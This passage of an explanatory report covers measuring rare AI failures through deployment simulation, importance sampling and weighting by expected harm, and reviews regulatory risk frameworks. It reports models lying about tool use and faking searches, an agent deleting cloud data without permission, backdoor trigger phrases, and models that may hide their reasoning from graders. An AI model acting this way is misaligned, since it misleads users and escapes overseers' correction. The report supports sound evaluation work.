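These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

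| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulation | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The comparison with last time's rates scored the forecasts by average cross-entropy. This is the same measure as a language model's average loss, and it also gives rare events little weight here. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts moved the overall score about 70 times as much as its better forecast for extremism did.

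The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

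### How rare a failure the simulation can find

For a sample of about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues report a detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour that occurs at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample. They assume that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least 10 times, and a behaviour expected to appear 20 times has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allow for up to ten new behaviours, so the total chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent.

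If one appearance were enough and there were only one new behaviour to look for, the same calculation would reduce to the rule of three and give a limit of 3/700,000, or about 1 in 230,000. For known behaviours, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit at 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could still happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all in a million simulated ones.

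OpenAI has since made the method a regular part of its safety reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used it on internal coding work and predicted an increase in actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. But the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

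OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but the sample is small for estimating how often rare events occur. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

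### What each method assumes

| | Extreme-value forecast | Importance sampling | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries | Researchers choose fixed queries | Future conversations resemble recent ones |
| Sample size in the experiments | 100 to 1,000 queries | 500 to 1,000 answers per query | Hundreds of thousands of conversations |
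| How it recognises a failure | Mostly by the probability of a set sentence | A judge model | A grader model for known behaviours and an audit for new ones |
| Access needed | Answer probabilities, or many samples per query | The model's weights | Recent conversations |
| Main weakness | The line may bend beyond the test | The modified model may fail differently | Very rare failures don't appear in the sample |

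The methods can work together. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities that an extreme-value forecast needs. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more often in a simulation and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, which would help with failures too rare to show up in a random sample.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation using public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced their own data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the old conversations were still quite informative about current use.

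A grader's flags become less reliable as failures become rarer. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses and a grader wrongly flags one good response in 1,000. Among a million responses, the grader would flag about 10 real failures and about 1,000 good responses. Comparing forecasts with later results wouldn't reveal the problem if the same grader scored the responses used for both, because the forecast could correctly predict the number of flags even though almost all of them were mistakes.

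### Failures that all three would miss

The backdoors described earlier are a difficult case. Suppose a secret phrase makes a model misbehave every time, but appears in only one conversation in a billion. A simulation based on a million conversations would almost certainly not include the phrase. Importance sampling would find the behaviour only if the researchers happened to put the phrase in a query. An extreme-value forecast extrapolates from the riskiest test queries, but queries without the phrase may contain no trace of the backdoor.

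When a model gains a new tool, people start sending requests that no earlier conversation contains. Attackers also change their approach once they see what a model refuses. In both cases, the inputs after release come from a different distribution than the test inputs, so more samples from the old distribution, however many, would not correct the estimated failure rate.

All three methods also miss harm that the grader doesn't recognise. OpenAI's graders read a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. The main experiments also judged one response at a time, so they miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

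Developers can search for such failures directly, by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave or by training it to misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that will occur. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

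## How much weight safety evaluations should give rare inputs

To judge how safe a model is, developers need to consider how bad each kind of failure is as well as how often it happens. A chatbot that often gets film release dates wrong may do less harm than one that very occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of medicine.

### Expected harm

Divide the requests a model receives into types. For each type g, write f_g for its share of all requests, p_g for the model's failure rate on it and s_g for the severity of a typical failure. The expected harm per request is

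H = Σ f_g p_g s_g

Severity can be in any unit, such as money or days of illness, as long as it is the same for every type.

Suppose 99.9 percent of requests to a health chatbot are ordinary questions. The chatbot fails on one in 100,000 of these, with a severity of 1. The other 0.1 percent come from people in a medical emergency, and it fails on one in 100 of those, with a severity of 1,000. The table shows the results over 100 million requests.

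| Type | Requests | Failures | Total harm | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 99.9 million | 999 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Emergencies | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The two types produce almost the same number of failures, but emergencies cause nearly all the harm. Halving the failure rate on either type would cut total failures by about 25 percent. Halving it on emergencies would cut the harm by about half, while halving it on ordinary questions would cut the harm by only 0.05 percent. A developer who tracked only the overall failure rate, about 1 in 50,000, could not tell these two improvements apart.

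### How many tests each type should get

If the developer drew 10,000 tests at random from real requests, only about ten would be emergencies. The chatbot would pass all ten about 90 percent of the time. If it failed one, its measured failure rate in emergencies would be 10 percent, ten times the true rate.

If n_g is the number of tests of type g, the variance of the estimated harm is

Σ f_g² s_g² p_g(1 − p_g) / n_g

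For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when n_g is proportional to

f_g s_g √(p_g(1 − p_g))

This comes to 0.0032 for ordinary questions and 0.0995 for emergencies, so emergencies should get 97 percent of the tests.

| | Random sample | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ordinary questions | 9,990 | 308 |
| Tests of emergencies | 10 | 9,692 |
| Standard error, relative to the true harm | 314% | 10% |

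A random sample would need about 9.4 million tests to be as precise. Rolf and colleagues proved a similar result for weighted averages of group losses. Groups whose losses vary more should supply more of the sample, and each of their examples should count for less. They trace this kind of allocation to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on surveys.

About 1 percent of the 10,000 tests would now fail, nearly 500 times the failure rate in real use. To correct for this, the developer multiplies the failure rate on each type by that type's share of real requests, and also by its severity when estimating harm. Angell and colleagues make the same kind of correction when they use importance sampling for rare answers. Because the developer can choose what to test separately from how to count the results, even someone who cares only about the average user can have good reason to test mostly rare inputs.

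The formula has a practical weakness, because it uses the failure rates the tests are meant to find. If the chatbot passed all 308 tests of ordinary questions, its failure rate on them could still be as high as 1 percent by the rule of three. At that rate, ordinary questions would cause about as much harm as emergencies. Increasing those tests to 3,000 would lower the upper bound to 0.1 percent and raise the standard error of the estimated harm only from 10 to 12 percent. A sensible plan is to start with a small trial, use its results to allocate the remaining tests, and keep a minimum number of tests for every type of question.

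### Four ways to combine the results

Expected harm is a weighted average, but there are good arguments for other summaries. In this table, L_g is the loss or failure rate on group g, and developers can multiply it by severity in any of the formulas.

| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average over real use | Σ f_g L_g |
| Worst-group loss | max_g L_g |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The mean of the k largest L_g, where k is a share α of the groups, rounded up |
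| Pure worst case | max_x L(x), over every input x that someone could enter |

The average failure rate over real use is the natural choice when failures are minor and reversible. It counts every failure equally, whoever experiences it, and minimising it minimises the total number of failures. The same reasoning applies when some failures are worse than others, if each is weighted by its severity.

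Worst-group loss doesn't depend on how common each group is, so speakers of a rare dialect aren't given less weight for being few. If the mix of users changes after release, the average loss still can't exceed the worst-group loss, provided that the loss within each group stays the same.

CVaR is a compromise between average loss and worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes it as less conservative than worst-group loss, because it averages the largest group losses instead of using only the largest. Developers can also apply it to single answers, without defining groups. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that CVaR approaches the worst case as α goes to zero.

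Judging a model only by its worst case makes sense for failures so severe that no number of good answers could make up for them, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands. Ordinary tests can't establish that such a failure will never happen, however many are run, so developers need another safeguard, such as keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model or enforcing a fixed limit outside it. For example, a hospital pump that can't deliver more than a safe dose protects patients even if the model controlling it sets the dose too high.

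These summaries can favour different models. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of request:

| Model | Failure rates | Average | Worst type | CVaR, worst 10% of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% on two types, 1% on the others | 2.4% | 15% | 15% |
| B | 10% on two types, 3% on the others | 3.7% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 12% on one type, 3% on the others | 3.45% | 12% | 7.5% |

Model A has the best average, model B has the best result on its worst type of input, and model C has the best CVaR. More testing wouldn't settle which model is best, because that depends on which of these measures matters most.

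CVaR also requires a choice of α. Smaller values need more data, since the worst 1 percent of 1,000 answers is only ten. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers in the energy sector often use values from 0.1 to 0.01, and that others have estimated α from the choices people make. It also describes how to train a single language model that users can set to different levels of caution. On three benchmarks, this model closely matched models trained separately for each level.

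### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a model to minimise the worst-group loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and updating the model to lower the weighted loss. *CTC-DRO* (2025) applies this approach to speech recognition, with languages as the groups.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested models on three tasks where a misleading shortcut usually works. In the first, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the second, most of the blond people were women, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images showed blond men. The third task was to judge whether one sentence follows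 from another or contradicts it, where words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

At first, group DRO helped on the bird task but made little or no difference on the other two. The models had memorised their training data, so the training loss was close to zero for every group, which left no worst group to improve. The method worked much better when the researchers prevented memorisation by strongly penalising large parameters or stopping training early. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO, using the strong penalty for images and early stopping for sentences.

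| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% → 96.6% | 60.0% → 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% → 93.5% | 41.1% → 86.7% |
| Sentences | 82.5% → 81.4% | 65.7% → 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 46 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by about 1 point. Whether that change reduces harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If blond men were the worst group both before and after, then among 100,000 hair-colour images the new model would classify about 390 more blond men correctly but misclassify about 1,690 more of the other people. It would do less harm than the old model only if a mistake about a blond man were more than about four times as bad as a mistake about anyone else.

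These were classifiers with four or six groups, so the downside in a large language model could be quite different. Memorisation should be less of a problem in pretraining than in fine-tuning on a small dataset, because models usually see most of their pretraining data only about once.

In experiments with images, Rolf and colleagues found that group DRO reduced the losses of individual groups more than oversampling the small group did. Both methods helped most when a group had very little training data, but neither worked as well as starting with well-balanced data. When developers can collect more data from a neglected group, doing so is probably better than relying on either method.

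A softer version avoids putting all the weight on one group. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows as the group weights move away from equality. The resulting weights are proportional to

e^(L_g/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For three groups with losses of 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 gives weights of 9, 24 and 67 percent, while λ = 10 gives 30, 33 and 37 percent. Very large values of λ weight all groups equally, and values close to zero bring back the strict worst-group method.

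### Frequency and severity are guesses

Nobody knows the right severities to use when calculating expected harm, but an ordinary failure rate also relies on a guess about severity, because it counts every failure as equally bad. For the health chatbot, that guess would be much worse than most others.

We can check how much the conclusions depend on the severity of failures in emergencies:

| Severity of a failure in an emergency | Emergencies' share of the harm | Best share of the tests |
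|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |

Even if 1,000 is a hundred times too high, emergencies still cause most of the harm. The best allocation of tests depends more on this number, but a developer who is unsure of it could give each type of input about half the tests and still learn far more about emergencies than from a random sample.

Guessing probabilities is a bigger problem for catastrophes. If a disaster has a severity of a million and a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, its expected harm could be from 0.001 to 10. Adding that to the harm from ordinary failures would produce a total that mostly reflects one very uncertain guess. It is better to report such risks separately, with a range.

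### When the worst group is mostly noise

The group with the highest loss may be one that no model could predict well. If a dataset includes random passwords, a method that minimises worst-group loss could focus training almost entirely on them and teach the model nothing. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group would solve this, but developers rarely know that value. Safety tests that count harmful answers are less affected, because a model can avoid claiming to know a password even when it can't predict it.

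Chance can also make results misleading. Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 percent of requests in every group, and researchers run 100 tests per group. With 10 groups, the worst one will typically appear to have a failure rate of about 3 percent. With 1,000 groups, that rises to about 5 percent. Anyone who divides the data finely enough will find a group that looks bad. With only one request per group, a single failure makes the worst group's failure rate 100 percent.

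Researchers can protect themselves by defining the groups before they see the results and retesting the worst ones on new inputs. In the example, retesting would usually bring the apparent 5 percent back down to about 1 percent. They can also calculate CVaR over a share of real use instead of a share of the groups. A group with 0.001 percent of requests can then make up at most a thousandth of the worst 1 percent, however finely they divide the data.

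*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) criticises the common practice of choosing between models by their worst group alone, because it ignores evidence from the other groups and assumes that the worst group in the validation data resembles the worst one in later use. The paper proposes ranking groups from worst to best and giving weight to several of the worst, with the weight decreasing down the list.

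None of this justifies ignoring small groups. If a group has few tests and severe failures, a noisy result is a reason to collect more data rather than switch to median loss, which would hide the problem.

### When attackers choose the inputs

The formula for expected harm assumes that the frequency of a type of input doesn't depend on how the model behaves, which is untrue when attackers choose the inputs. Once someone finds a request that makes a model misbehave, they can repeat it, automate it or publish it.

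*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a behavioural tail by the combination of model, performance measure and input distribution. The same model can therefore have a tiny failure rate with ordinary users and a large one with attackers.

Safety evaluations should also account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of working, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the chance per attempt tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, lowers that to 39 percent, a drop of only about 60 percent. For misuse, a more useful estimate multiplies the number of likely attackers by the chance that a persistent one succeeds and by the harm that would follow.

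### Harms too rare to count

Self-driving cars illustrate how hard it is to measure the most severe failures directly. Human driving in the United States results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete.

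Minor crashes and near misses are far more common than fatal crashes, so developers can measure them with much less driving. But the ratio of minor crashes to deaths may differ between software and human drivers. A self-driving car that avoids almost every small collision could still fail badly in an unusual situation, such as an overturned lorry across the road.

Near misses can also provide evidence about AI models. If a model tries to delete a hospital's records and a permission check stops it, nobody is harmed, but the attempt still helps developers estimate how often such harm could occur.

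### What regulators and companies ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that follow the chapter must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps people carry out large cyberattacks. The estimate can use numbers, such as ranges for the probability and the damage in euros, or words such as "unlikely" and "high".

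Companies must also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The code lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but it doesn't prescribe how many tests to run on rare inputs.

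AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's risk management process far more demanding than what the industry does now. However, the code's risk tiers depend mainly on what a model is capable of, and companies may choose whether to add estimates of how likely harm is. Capability tiers suit deliberate misuse, because attackers will look for whatever a model can do, but they are less informative about accidents, where the failure rate matters more.

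The companies' own frameworks vary in how they handle likelihood and severity:

- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates both for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It mostly uses tiers that describe what a model could do. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as having reached it.
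- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate steps for assessing the risk before and after safeguards and for deciding whether to accept it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the aim as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

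These frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Bad medical advice that killed 100 people one at a time would not meet that threshold. The EU code's incident rules are broader in this respect, since a company must report even a single death within ten days of learning that its model led to it.

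OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "measurable" among five criteria for the risks the company tracks. This criterion is reasonable for a system that relies on tests, but the rarest failures are often the hardest to measure. A risk with high expected harm could therefore get less attention because the evidence about it is poor.

Ratings in words are difficult to check. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its rating of the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of a different risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these words whether that means a rise from one in a million to one in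 100,000 or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A numerical range would also be partly a guess, but outsiders could compare it with other estimates and see how much it had changed.
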